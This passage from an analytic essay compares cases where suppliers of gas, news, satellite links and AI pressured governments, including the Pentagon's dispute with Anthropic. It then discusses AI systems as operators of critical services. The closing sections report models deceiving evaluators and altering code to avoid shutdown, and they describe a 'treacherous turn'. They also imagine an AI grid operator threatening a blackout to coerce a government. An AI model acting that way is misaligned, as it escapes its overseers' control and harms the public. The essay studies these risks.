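Wagner's model fits this exchange well, since Russia gave up revenue for a political concession. But the discount was worth so much to Ukraine because the 2009 contract, signed during a cut-off, had set such a high price. Yanukovych was also friendlier to Moscow than his predecessor and might have extended the lease for less. In November 2013, after months of Russian trade restrictions, he shelved an agreement with the EU. Russia then promised him $15 billion in loans and cut the gas price by about a third. Protesters drove him from office the following February. Together these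 deals are the best evidence that a supplier's hold over a country can produce political concessions, although the supplier was in effect a neighbouring state with an army and a large market of its own.

In 2022 Russia tried the same thing on a much richer group of customers. After the EU imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin demanded that "unfriendly" countries pay for gas in roubles. Gazprom cut off Poland, Bulgaria, Finland and several companies that refused, while some large buyers accepted a scheme that converted their payments into roubles. Over the summer Gazprom reduced the flow through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany, and in early September it stopped the flow entirely. A Kremlin spokesman blamed the sanctions and said that supplies would not fully resume until Western countries lifted them.

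European governments kept the sanctions, added new ones and continued to arm Ukraine, even though refusing to yield was expensive. Gas briefly cost more than €300 a megawatt-hour, over ten times its normal level, and governments set aside hundreds of billions of euros to help households and firms.

Europe made up for the lost gas partly by using less. EU consumption fell by about 55 billion cubic metres in 2022, or 13%, and imports of liquefied gas by ship rose by a similar amount. Germany had no terminal for liquefied gas when the war began and opened its first in December 2022. It also took control of Gazprom's German subsidiary, which owned the country's largest gas store, but it could not seize the wells in Siberia. Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell from over 40% in 2021 to about 15% in 2023.

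Gazprom's leverage was greatest in August 2022, before the storage sites were full, and it shrank with each month that Europe held out, as in the worked example with the 90-day takeover. The company lost about $7 billion in 2023, its first annual loss in more than two decades. Europe was also lucky that the winter was mild and that it could outbid poorer countries for gas shipped by sea. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which could not match those prices, had blackouts.

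After the 2009 cut-off, the EU required countries to prepare for the loss of their largest gas source and made pipelines work in both directions. But Germany built two more pipelines to Russia, and bought a larger share of its gas there in 2021 than in 2009. Governments find substitutes after a first cut-off only if they conclude that the supplier might cut them off again.

### Meta's news blocks

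Meta, the owner of Facebook, has twice blocked news on its service across a whole country in disputes over laws that would make it pay publishers. In February 2021 the Australian parliament was debating a bill that let an arbitrator set the payment if a platform and a publisher could not agree. On 18 February Facebook stopped showing news to Australians. It also blocked the pages of health departments, charities and emergency services during the pandemic, and called that a mistake.

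Five days later the government agreed to amend the bill. Before applying the law to a platform, it would have to consider the platform's existing deals with publishers and give the platform a month's notice. Platforms and publishers would also have to try mediation before arbitration. Parliament passed the amended bill, and Meta restored the news and signed contracts with several publishers. The government did not apply the arbitration rules to Meta, and in March 2024 the company announced that it would not renew the contracts.

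Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and Meta blocked news there from August. That month wildfires forced about 20,000 people to leave the northern city of Yellowknife, and residents could not share news reports about the fires on Facebook. The prime minister, Justin Trudeau, accused Meta of putting profits ahead of people's safety. His government stopped advertising on Facebook and Instagram but did not exempt the company. Google had also threatened to block news, but it got a better result by negotiating. In November it agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year, well below the C$172 million that officials had expected.

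The main difference may have been how much each government had to concede to end the block. Australia could satisfy Meta with a few changes to a bill that had not yet passed, and publishers would still get some money. In Canada, Meta wanted to pay nothing, so the government would have had to give up the purpose of a law it had just enacted. Neither block hurt Meta much, since by its own account news made up less than 3% of what users saw. Users could go straight to a newspaper's website, so the publishers suffered more than the public did.

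Both disputes were about Meta's own business, and neither shows political power in the narrow sense. But the Australian dispute shows that platforms don't always lose to determined governments. Meta, a foreign company, withdrew part of its service, and within a week the elected government had amended a bill to get it back.

### Starlink over Crimea

For most people, Meta's blocks were an annoyance, but Ukraine's army could lose ground if its satellite link failed. SpaceX's Starlink network uses more than 11,000 satellites (Keith, 2026, *Debate About Nationalizing Starlink Beginning to Bubble Up, From Left and Right*). Ukraine has depended on it since early in the war, when Russia destroyed or jammed other networks. Ukrainian police cannot reach the satellites, the engineers or the owner.

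In 2022 the Ukrainian military asked Elon Musk to switch on Starlink near Sevastopol for a drone attack on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. He refused, and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

Musk did not ask for anything in return, so Ukraine had no demand to give in to. His refusal concerned where the service would work and what customers could use it for. But because the customer was a country at war, those terms let one businessman decide whether it could carry out an attack on an enemy fleet. A narrow definition of political power excludes this case, which is a fair objection to the definition.

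Threats involving Starlink can also come from its home government. In February 2025 Reuters reported that an American envoy had warned President Volodymyr Zelensky that Ukraine could lose the service if it did not sign a deal on critical minerals. Keith notes that Musk called the report false. Ukraine signed a minerals deal two months later. Even if the report was right, the threat to Starlink may not have been why Ukraine signed, because it also depended on American weapons and intelligence.

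### The speed limit of October 2026

By 2026 Ukraine was also using Starshield, a more secure version of Starlink for governments and armed forces. On the night of 13 October, drones with Starshield terminals began to lose their connection when they flew faster than about 160 kilometres an hour (Playtech, *Internetul lui Musk, Starshield, din nou restricționat în Ucraina*). Ukraine uses Starshield to guide interceptors into Russia's jet-powered attack drones and to strike depots and command posts up to about 200 kilometres behind the front, and some of its most common drones could now fly at only half their usual speed (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*).

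Days earlier, Musk and President Donald Trump had criticised Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries, and Trump had blamed the attacks for high fuel prices. Many Ukrainians therefore suspected that they were being punished. The people who could have imposed a punishment gave conflicting accounts.

Musk wrote on 14 October that the US government controlled Starshield and that "the US military and ultimately POTUS" decided any limits. Trump told reporters that he hadn't done it and didn't think Musk had. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon had issued no directives and Starlink could enforce its own terms of service. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said Ukraine did not have access to Starshield at all, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine's Military Starlink Network Slowdown*.

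Journalists' anonymous sources also disagreed about who gave the order. Banco and Slattery (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, that it was somebody in the White House. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was Musk. Some of its sources said he acted on his own, while another said he had first spoken to senior officials, including Trump. People familiar with the matter also attributed the restrictions to Musk in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. SpaceX staff called the White House during the uproar to agree on a common version of events, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Disrupted Ukraine's Drones*.

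On 24 October Ukraine announced that its drones could again stay connected at over 400 kilometres an hour. Trump told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had asked Musk to ease the restrictions (Mint's *Who ordered Starlink speed restrictions on Ukraine?*). Hours after the announcement, Musk wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for offensive drone strikes and that "that loophole was closed last week". He did not say who had closed it (KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026)). He still maintained that Starshield was the government's responsibility. Ukraine denied the violation, and one of Zelensky's advisers said it was "physically unable" to use Starlink for such attacks (The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026)).

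On 12 November Zelensky reported that the limit had returned along the front and over Russian-occupied territory, although a source in his defence ministry said that it applied only over the occupied areas. SpaceX told Ukrainian officials that any problem was technical, and told the press that nothing had changed. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*, Zelensky objected that a limit drawn along the line of occupation treated occupied land as "not ours". The limit also put Ukraine at a military disadvantage, because Ukraine preferred to shoot down Russian drones before they reached the territory it held.

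When Zelensky was asked in late November who was responsible, he said it was "technically SpaceX" but that he did not know who was responsible politically. On 1 December a NATO official could not say who was making the decisions either, according to Voice of America's *Рубіо*. The next day Ukraine's foreign minister complained that speed limits remained, while Rubio said that Starlink was working as intended and that the Starshield contracts were not final (LB.ua's *Сибіга* (2026)).

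The restrictions clearly hurt Ukraine, but nobody has published a demand that Ukraine had to meet to get them lifted. *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026) reports that some Ukrainians thought the November limit was meant to make them give up territory. However, a Ukrainian official said the subject had not come up at that week's talks with Russia. Ukraine made no known concession either, and it attacked a chemical plant deep inside Russia on the day the service returned in October.

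If the White House gave the order, the US government held the power, much as it did when sanctions led to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor losing his email account. If Musk acted alone, he weakened the air defences of a country at war, and his own president had to ask him to stop. That would be a more serious exception to the pattern than anything Meta has done, even if he demanded nothing.

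### Calls for nationalisation and alternatives

The dispute quickly became an argument about who should control SpaceX. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, urged Democrats to prepare to nationalise it, so that officials responsible for foreign policy would make such decisions. Jonathan Last, an editor at the conservative but anti-Trump publication The Bulwark, also considered nationalisation, as well as breaking the company up or regulating it more strictly, and said he would worry even if a different billionaire owned it.

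Four Republicans in Congress joined Democratic senators in calling for an investigation. Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Senate's armed services committee, said the country relied too heavily on one company and wanted to fund more competition in building and launching satellites. He also thought systems like Starshield should operate only under government control (InternetUA, *Сенатор-республіканець стурбований впливом Маска на питання національної безпеки*, 2026). After the November election, in which Democrats gained at least eight Senate seats, two Democratic senators told Musk to preserve every record of who had authorised the restrictions, and the party promised to pursue the matter in the new Congress (Hull, *Democrat Senators ask Musk to preserve documents on Starlink in Ukraine*, 2026).

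These reactions fit the idea that dependence on a service attracts government control, at least in the operator's home country. But nationalisation would not protect Ukraine, because it would give the decision to the White House, where Reuters' sources say the order came from.

Countries outside the United States can only look for substitutes, which are slow to develop. On 22 October, Ukraine signed a letter of intent with the satellite company ICEYE and the telecommunications company Nokia to explore a system of its own. Ukrainian officials admit the planned network will not come close to replacing SpaceX's. Ukraine's current agreement with the US government runs out in mid-2027. Taiwan had already committed $1.3 billion to its own satellites. The Canadian province of Ontario cancelled a $100 million Starlink contract in response to American tariffs, and talks on a much larger Italian military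 contract stalled. Amazon is still launching the satellites for a rival network.

A country that depends on a foreign operator is also vulnerable to anyone who can threaten that operator. This is an additional worry for Taiwan because Musk's car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai, which critics fear China could use to pressure him during a crisis.

### Which conditions recur

The table compares the cases on four conditions that could explain why a government gave way. Takeover time here includes the time needed to find another supplier.

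| Case | Takeover time | Jurisdiction over the operator | Backing by another state | Staff willing to act together | What the government gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulster, 1974 | Longer than the strike | Full: the state owned the power stations | None | Yes | The power-sharing Executive |
| Guatemala, 1954 | Years for a new road and port | Full over land and track | Decisive, from the United States | Not tested | Árbenz's presidency and the land reform |
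| Gazprom in Ukraine, 2009–10 | Years | None over the gas fields | Russia owned the supplier | Not tested | A higher price, then a longer naval lease |
| Gazprom in the EU, 2022 | About a year | Only over local subsidiaries | Russia owned the supplier | Not tested | Payment terms, from some buyers |
| Meta in Australia, 2021 | Minutes to find news elsewhere | Partial | Some American objections | Not tested | Amendments to a bill |
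| Meta in Canada, from 2023 | Minutes to find news elsewhere | Partial | Some American objections | Not tested | Nothing known |
| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 and 2026 | Years | None | Disputed | Not tested | Nothing known |

An operator seems to have more power over a government that would need a long time to replace the service, but that alone is not enough to make the government give in. The EU needed about a year to replace most of its Russian gas and still refused to lift its sanctions. Ukraine made concessions to the same supplier, but it was much poorer than the EU and had a pro-Russian president.

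Governments more often lacked jurisdiction over the operator in these cases than in those of the domestic utilities that regulators and presidents brought under control. Gazprom and SpaceX could restrict their services without fearing that the affected country would arrest their managers. In Ulster the government had full legal control and a large army there, but the staff acted together, which made the law almost useless. An operator may need only one of these advantages, either being outside the government's jurisdiction or having a staff that acts together.

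Where another state backed the operator, that state gained the most or applied most of the pressure. The naval lease went to Russia's fleet, and the CIA removed Árbenz. Divided loyalties also helped the operators. Most unionist voters had turned against the Executive before the power cuts began, and Árbenz's officers would not defend him. The table does not measure divided loyalties, which may matter as much as the four conditions it does measure.

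Seven cases are too few to show which of these conditions is necessary, especially since they were chosen because they are famous. Ulster is the only case where control of a service clearly won a political demand, though the Sevastopol lease may be a second. No private owner in the seven cases forced a political concession from its own government by threatening to stop a service. The number of successes could change if the records SpaceX has to preserve show that Musk slowed Starshield on his own to make Ukraine stop attacking refineries, and that Ukraine quietly agreed.

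## Whether the pattern holds for AI companies

While Ukraine was arguing with SpaceX over how fast Ukrainian drones could fly, the American military was in court with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Both disputes were about what a military customer could do with a company's service, but Anthropic's dispute was with its own government.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and their rivals still have owners, managers and staff, so the tests for other operators also apply to them. (AI systems that run services themselves raise further questions.)

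### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first AI model the military allowed to handle classified data, according to Common Dreams. US forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

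Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that the Pentagon accepted these limits for more than a year. In September 2025, officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic offered to relax other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with huge amounts of data about Americans.

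On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth threatened to either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or commandeer Claude under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused. He called the threats "inherently contradictory" because they treated Claude as both dangerous and essential (DW). The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance.

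On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day, but ordered the company to keep serving the military for up to six months. He formally excluded Anthropic on 3 March under two laws, and a memo three days later gave the military and its contractors 180 days to remove the company's products. Hegseth had first said that contractors could do no business with Anthropic, but the formal exclusion let them use Claude in work for other customers.

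Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that one violated the company's right to free speech because officials had wanted "to make a public example" of the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and that designation alone was enough to keep Anthropic out.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026), and the court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive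 in three major cases since 2018.

### Could Anthropic interfere with military operations?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in a memo that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" over the military. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed an overseas operation. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a battle, and the court's majority found that fear reasonable.

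The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. The court's majority agreed that the law did not require malice, but Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought it did (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

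Anthropic replied that once Claude runs on the military's classified systems, the company cannot change it, turn it off or see how people use it. It pointed out that a real saboteur would have signed the contract and kept quiet. It also asked why the Pentagon would keep using Claude for six months if the danger was urgent, and why officials had not simply cancelled the contract.

The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

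If Anthropic's account is right, it had much less control over the military's Claude than a power company has over a city's electricity. It could refuse to supply new versions, but the old one would keep working and become outdated over months. The government's concern is more convincing about restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model before delivery. Claude might refuse an order without anyone at the company deciding to interfere, and testing cannot reveal every case in which it would refuse.

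### Who needed whom

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon do more with Claude, but it did not threaten to withdraw it, and Amodei said the company would help with an orderly move to another supplier. The dispute was also entirely about the terms of the service, so it would not have shown political power even if Anthropic had won. The dispute does show something about each side's leverage.

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Its full value, $200 million, was about a quarter of 1% of the $81.3 billion the company raised when it listed its shares in November. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), which refused in April to suspend the exclusion, cited evidence that the publicity had been good for Anthropic's business. The supply-chain label could do more damage than losing the contract, because it also affected sales to the military's contractors. Anthropic claims to have lost billions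 of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed the figure.

The Pentagon could also manage without Anthropic, though not immediately. Before the February deadline, it had already signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and was reportedly close to one with Google. It allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which is a rough official estimate of how long a replacement would need to take over. The military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That war began within days of the dispute, and the appeals court cited it as a reason not to make the military keep an "unwanted vendor".

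Officials remained interested in Anthropic's newer technology. In May Michael described its Mythos model, which is particularly good at finding and fixing security flaws in software, as "a separate national security moment" for the whole government. In September the Pentagon reaffirmed the exclusion despite comments by the commerce secretary. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that the administration was not entirely aligned. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said that the company was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war.

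Mythos therefore gave officials a reason to stay in contact with Anthropic, but it did not get the exclusion lifted. This fits Baldwin's view that power over one matter is hard to convert into power over another.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those clauses mean what they appear to, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. The contracts may differ over who decides whether a use is allowed, but the similarity makes it harder to believe that the dispute was only about the limits, as the appeals court's majority thought.

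### How easily users can change models

Most customers have more choice of AI models than of electricity grids. In late 2026 several American companies sell models that are close in general ability, and the lead often changes within months. Companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these, many of them Chinese, are weaker than the best closed models but good enough for much ordinary work. A customer that keeps such a model on its own machines can continue using it even if the developer wants to prevent that.

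Switching still takes work. Suppose a bank has built 50 tools on one company's model. Connecting them to another model might take an afternoon, but the new model will respond differently to some instructions, so the bank has to test every tool again. If testing each tool takes an engineer five days, ten engineers will need five weeks. A tool that carries out long tasks without supervision will probably take longer to test, since an early mistake can spoil all the later steps.

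Classified work adds further delays. The government spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a top-secret clearance, so bringing in an unvetted supplier could take far longer than 180 days. Some customers also need an ability that only one or two models have. An organisation that relies on Mythos to find security flaws might get little help from a rival that matches it only at common tasks such as writing emails.

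As with cloud computing, rivals might not have the capacity to take on all of a leading company's customers, and rival models may share suppliers. Anthropic discloses in its brief that Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least 10% of its stock, and both rent computing power to it. A customer who uses Claude and keeps Google's model as a backup could lose both if Google's data centres failed.

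In July 2024 OpenAI blocked access to its models from China, and Chinese companies quickly offered to move the affected customers to their own models. OpenAI did not ask for a concession, and few Chinese services relied on its models, so the episode is better evidence of how easily customers can find substitutes than of what an AI company could gain by threatening to withdraw.

### What AI companies need, and what the state can take

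An AI company needs data centres, electricity, chips and a constant supply of money. These give a government many ways to put pressure on it, especially in the United States, where most of the leading companies and much of their equipment are. A data centre is also as hard to move as a power station. The trained model is easier to move, because an employee could copy it onto a few disks and run it in another country with enough chips.

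Portability could help the state too. If officials seized a working copy, they might be able to run it on government computers within days, and according to Anthropic the military's version already runs without the company's help. A government can order a company to hand over a model, but it would need the researchers to keep the model competitive, and it can't easily force them to do their best work on the next one. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, so a government could not assume that staff from rival companies would help it take over.

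Utility law would help officials less with AI than with electricity, because American AI companies generally have no legal duty to serve customers. The Pentagon instead used purchasing law, which let it stop buying from Anthropic but would not have stopped the company from switching Claude off.

The September ruling could still discourage companies from threatening to withdraw service. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would now count as a supply-chain risk if it warned an agency that it would cut off service over unpaid bills. If so, a company that threatened a cutoff for political reasons could expect at least the same treatment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's objection that the ruling lets officials punish American companies merely for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

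### Proposals for public control

Ganesh Sitaraman's plan to extend utility law to AI divides the industry into layers. In an earlier article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he and Tejas Narechania distinguished chips, cloud computing, models and the applications built on them. The table shows how some traditional utility rules could apply to each layer.

| Layer | Possible rule | What it would prevent |
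|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sell to similar buyers on equal terms | Denying chips to a customer's rival |
| Cloud computing | Serve every lawful customer, and keep the cloud business separate from AI models | Favouring the cloud company's own model |
| Models | Give notice before ending service | Cutting off a hospital overnight |
| Applications | Let customers take their data elsewhere | Trapping customers with one supplier |

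These rules would make it harder for an AI company to carry out a threat to withdraw service, but a strict duty to serve would also limit its right to refuse dangerous uses. A power company can't cut off an army base because it disapproves of a war. If the same principle applied to Claude, the Pentagon would get much of what it wanted when it asked for "all lawful uses". Legislators could avoid this by writing limits on weapons and surveillance into the law, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

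Another proposal is for the government to supply AI itself, following the example of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that has generated and sold electricity since the 1930s. A public AI developer would give the government models it could substitute for private ones, and engineers who knew how to run them. It would struggle to match private companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but a model that is a year out of date could be good enough to keep a tax office or hospital working during a dispute. So far public projects are small. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

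Governments can also buy shares. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. China got more control over a ByteDance subsidiary with a 1% stake that came with a board seat. A large shareholding could make a government more lenient, since it would lose money whenever it fined the company.

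Nationalisation would give officials the most direct control but cost far more. Investors valued Anthropic at well over $1 trillion in November, and the American constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Unlike a utility's dams and power lines, an AI company's researchers could also leave after a takeover. SpaceX now owns xAI, so nationalising SpaceX, as some urged after the Starshield dispute, would also make the government the owner of an AI developer.

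The leading American companies have jointly accepted only the mildest measure. On 29 September 2026, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it is a poor substitute for a duty to continue service.

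### Thierer's case against state control

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has argued against this kind of control since long before today's AI companies existed. His *Unnatural Monopoly* (1994) blames much of AT&T's old monopoly over American telephones on government policy, made by officials who treated competing networks as wasteful. In *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities* (2012), he warned that utility rules could turn temporary market leaders into permanent ones, discourage innovation and threaten free speech.

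His argument applies well to AI models, since new companies have repeatedly caught up with established ones. A licence that only the largest companies could afford would remove rivals that customers could otherwise switch to. Opponents of state control can now also cite the Anthropic dispute. If Judge Lin was right, officials used a security law to punish a company for its opinions, and they would have had even more power over the company if the state had owned it.

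The case is weaker for chips and cloud computing, where a few companies have dominated for years. It is also weaker against rules that would not protect anyone from competition, such as a requirement to give a hospital 90 days' notice before cutting it off, although a small company might find that requirement expensive.

### What no AI company has tried

The nearest thing to an open withdrawal threat came in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Europe hardly depended on OpenAI then, and Altman was talking about a law that would regulate his company's own product.

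So far AI companies fit the pattern. The Pentagon excluded a supplier whose technology it was using in a war, and the supplier sued. But the Pentagon is an unusually powerful customer, and it had rival suppliers and its own copy of the model. Its victory in September is weak evidence of how a country would fare if its banks, hospitals and ministries all relied on one foreign company's AI. That country might have as little control over the company as Ukraine has over SpaceX.

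No AI company has yet openly threatened to withdraw a service that a whole society depends on. This is weak evidence of restraint, because no society yet depends on one AI company as it does on its electricity grid. The risk of such a threat would grow if one company's models became much better than everyone else's, or if organisations dismissed the staff who could do the work without AI. Open-weight models and rehearsed plans for switching providers would reduce the risk, but only for customers who had them ready before the threat.

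## Which constraints carry over when an AI system is the operator

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, people made the decision, and officials could pressure them and their company. Suppose instead that an AI system runs a country's electricity grid and has aims that its owners did not intend. The owners still hold the shares and the licence, but the system is the operator because it matches supply to demand, opens and closes the switches, and could stop doing so.

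*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces the danger to causes such as a badly specified objective or training that carries over to new situations in unexpected ways. Neither requires the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. For example, a system trained to keep the number of reported outages low might learn to obstruct the reporting. Staying switched on or controlling more equipment could help a system pursue many different aims, though this does not mean that every capable system will seek power.

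In 2026 several AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using software themselves, acted outside the permissions their developers had given them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes models that deceived evaluators in research settings or changed code to avoid a shutdown. It adds that some of this behaviour has appeared in deployed systems, where people often dismissed it as a glitch. According to the newspaper Eastern Eye, researchers want a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, and emergency powers for governments to restrict AI services temporarily.

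These incidents are good evidence that an AI operator might disobey its owners, but poor evidence that it could coerce a government. None of the agents ran a service that a whole society depended on, and none is known to have demanded a concession from a state. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned task may also have no lasting aim of its own.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept that an AI operator might disobey and still doubt that it would gain political power. The argument rests on what has restrained human operators:

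1. The operator's staff can refuse an order or leak a plan.
2. The state can punish the managers.
3. The state can seize the assets and have other people run them.
4. The state keeps its own force, information and administration.
5. Substitutes lie outside the operator's control.
6. The operator wants money, which the state protects.

An operator may not need all six constraints to fail to gain political power. In Ulster in 1974, for example, the British state had an army, but it was little help without people who could run the power stations.

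### Staff who are copies of one model

In the earlier example, 200 people knew how to restart a grid and the government needed any 20 of them. Suppose each person independently had an 80% chance of refusing. On average 40 people would help, and the chance that fewer than 20 would help is below one in a thousand.

If 200 copies of one model replaced the 200 people, the copies would share the same training. If they all responded alike and each had an 80% chance of refusing, there would be an 80% chance that they all refused.

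Real copies may not respond alike, because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on what has happened earlier in its task. A copy the government starts afresh might help to undo what another copy has done. The owners can also store and search everything the copies send one another, whereas human conspirators can meet in private, but these records help only if a person or another reliable system reads them in time. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that automated decisions may be too fast and too numerous for people to inspect directly, and that tests can miss behaviour that appears only in real use.

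### Punishment and money

An AI system has no liberty or savings to lose, but a government can still switch it off, retrain it or replace it. Whether that prospect deters the system depends on its aims. A system concerned only with its current task may have little reason to avoid being replaced afterwards. One with aims that span years has much more to lose, and is also more likely to want something from a government.

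The prospect of replacement, however, would probably give an AI system little reason to back down once it had threatened a blackout. An owner who withdraws a threat can hope to keep the business, but the AI system would probably face retraining either way.

For the same reason, an AI operator would be unwise to make the threat while people could still replace it. A demand would reveal that it had aims its owners did not intend, much as an open threat would have exposed the companies that held back power in California. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "treacherous turn" for the case where a system appears to share its developers' aims during training but reveals different ones once it is in use and capable enough. If this can happen, years of reliable service would be weaker evidence about an AI operator's aims than about a power company's.

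The system's owners and developers are still subject to the law. If a state holds them liable for what the system does, they have reason to test it carefully and to keep a way to stop it. But arresting them during a blackout would achieve little if they could not control the system either.

The desire for money also restrains human operators, since Wagner's argument implies that they will usually prefer a higher price to a political favour. An AI system might have no use for dividends. If its aims required many more data centres, it might value a change in planning law more than any electricity tariff it could charge. Under Wagner's model, it would then use its bargaining power to get the law changed.

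Almost any long-term aim requires resources that people supply. An AI system needs electricity and chips, which wear out, and people have to repair power lines after storms. Robots cannot yet do most of this work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe technology companies' humanoid robots as rudimentary but expect them to become much more agile.

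An AI system that needs people to maintain it has reason to stay on good terms with the state that protects its suppliers. But this dependence takes effect slowly. A data centre could run for months without new chips, so needing them would restrain a system with plans for the next decade more than it would help a government in the first week of a blackout.

### When the state uses the same model

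When presidents seized companies in the past, they had soldiers, officials and advisers who did not work for those companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) stresses how much governments rely on people who can question orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces. If AI systems did much of this work, a minister who wanted to take control from an AI operator might have to ask another copy of the same model how to do it.

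Suppose an AI model runs the grid. The regulator uses the same model to judge whether a safety shutdown is justified, the army uses it to plan operations, and the backup supplier uses it to run its power stations. If the grid's copy wrongly concluded that a shutdown was necessary, the regulator's copy might make the same mistake and approve it, even if the two copies never coordinated.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which look separate can fail together in this way, like payment methods that share one telecommunications network. Extra copies of a faulty system are also a poor backup because, although they may keep the service running, they give officials more to find and switch off.

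The sceptic can reply that separate AI systems, like separate companies, need not cooperate. A regulator can buy its model from a different developer than the operator does, and the backup supplier can use a third. Models from different companies may share some weaknesses, because their developers use similar methods and train on much of the same public text, but they are likely to be more independent than copies of one model.

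This variety is less certain to last. *Takeover Not Required* is a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. The essay accepts that different models are now best at different tasks, but argues that buyers switch to the best model they can afford and that every leading company is trying to build one that is best at everything. If one company succeeded, the grid operator, the regulator and the army might all choose its model for sensible reasons. To prevent this, a government would have to make some of them use a worse model.

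### A seized grid, with and without a crew

Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid threatens a blackout unless the government repeals a law unrelated to electricity. The government refuses, the system cuts the power, and soldiers enter the control centre.

In one version of the story, the government has a trained human crew in reserve. Technicians disconnect the AI system from the power stations and substations, and the crew takes over with its own passwords and instruments. The crew has practised restarting this grid, so officials know roughly how long the restart will take.

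In the other version, the government has no crew. The soldiers take the building just as quickly, but nobody there knows how to balance the grid. The government may find retired engineers, borrow staff from a neighbouring country or try another AI model. None of them has run this grid in its current form, so they have to learn during the blackout.

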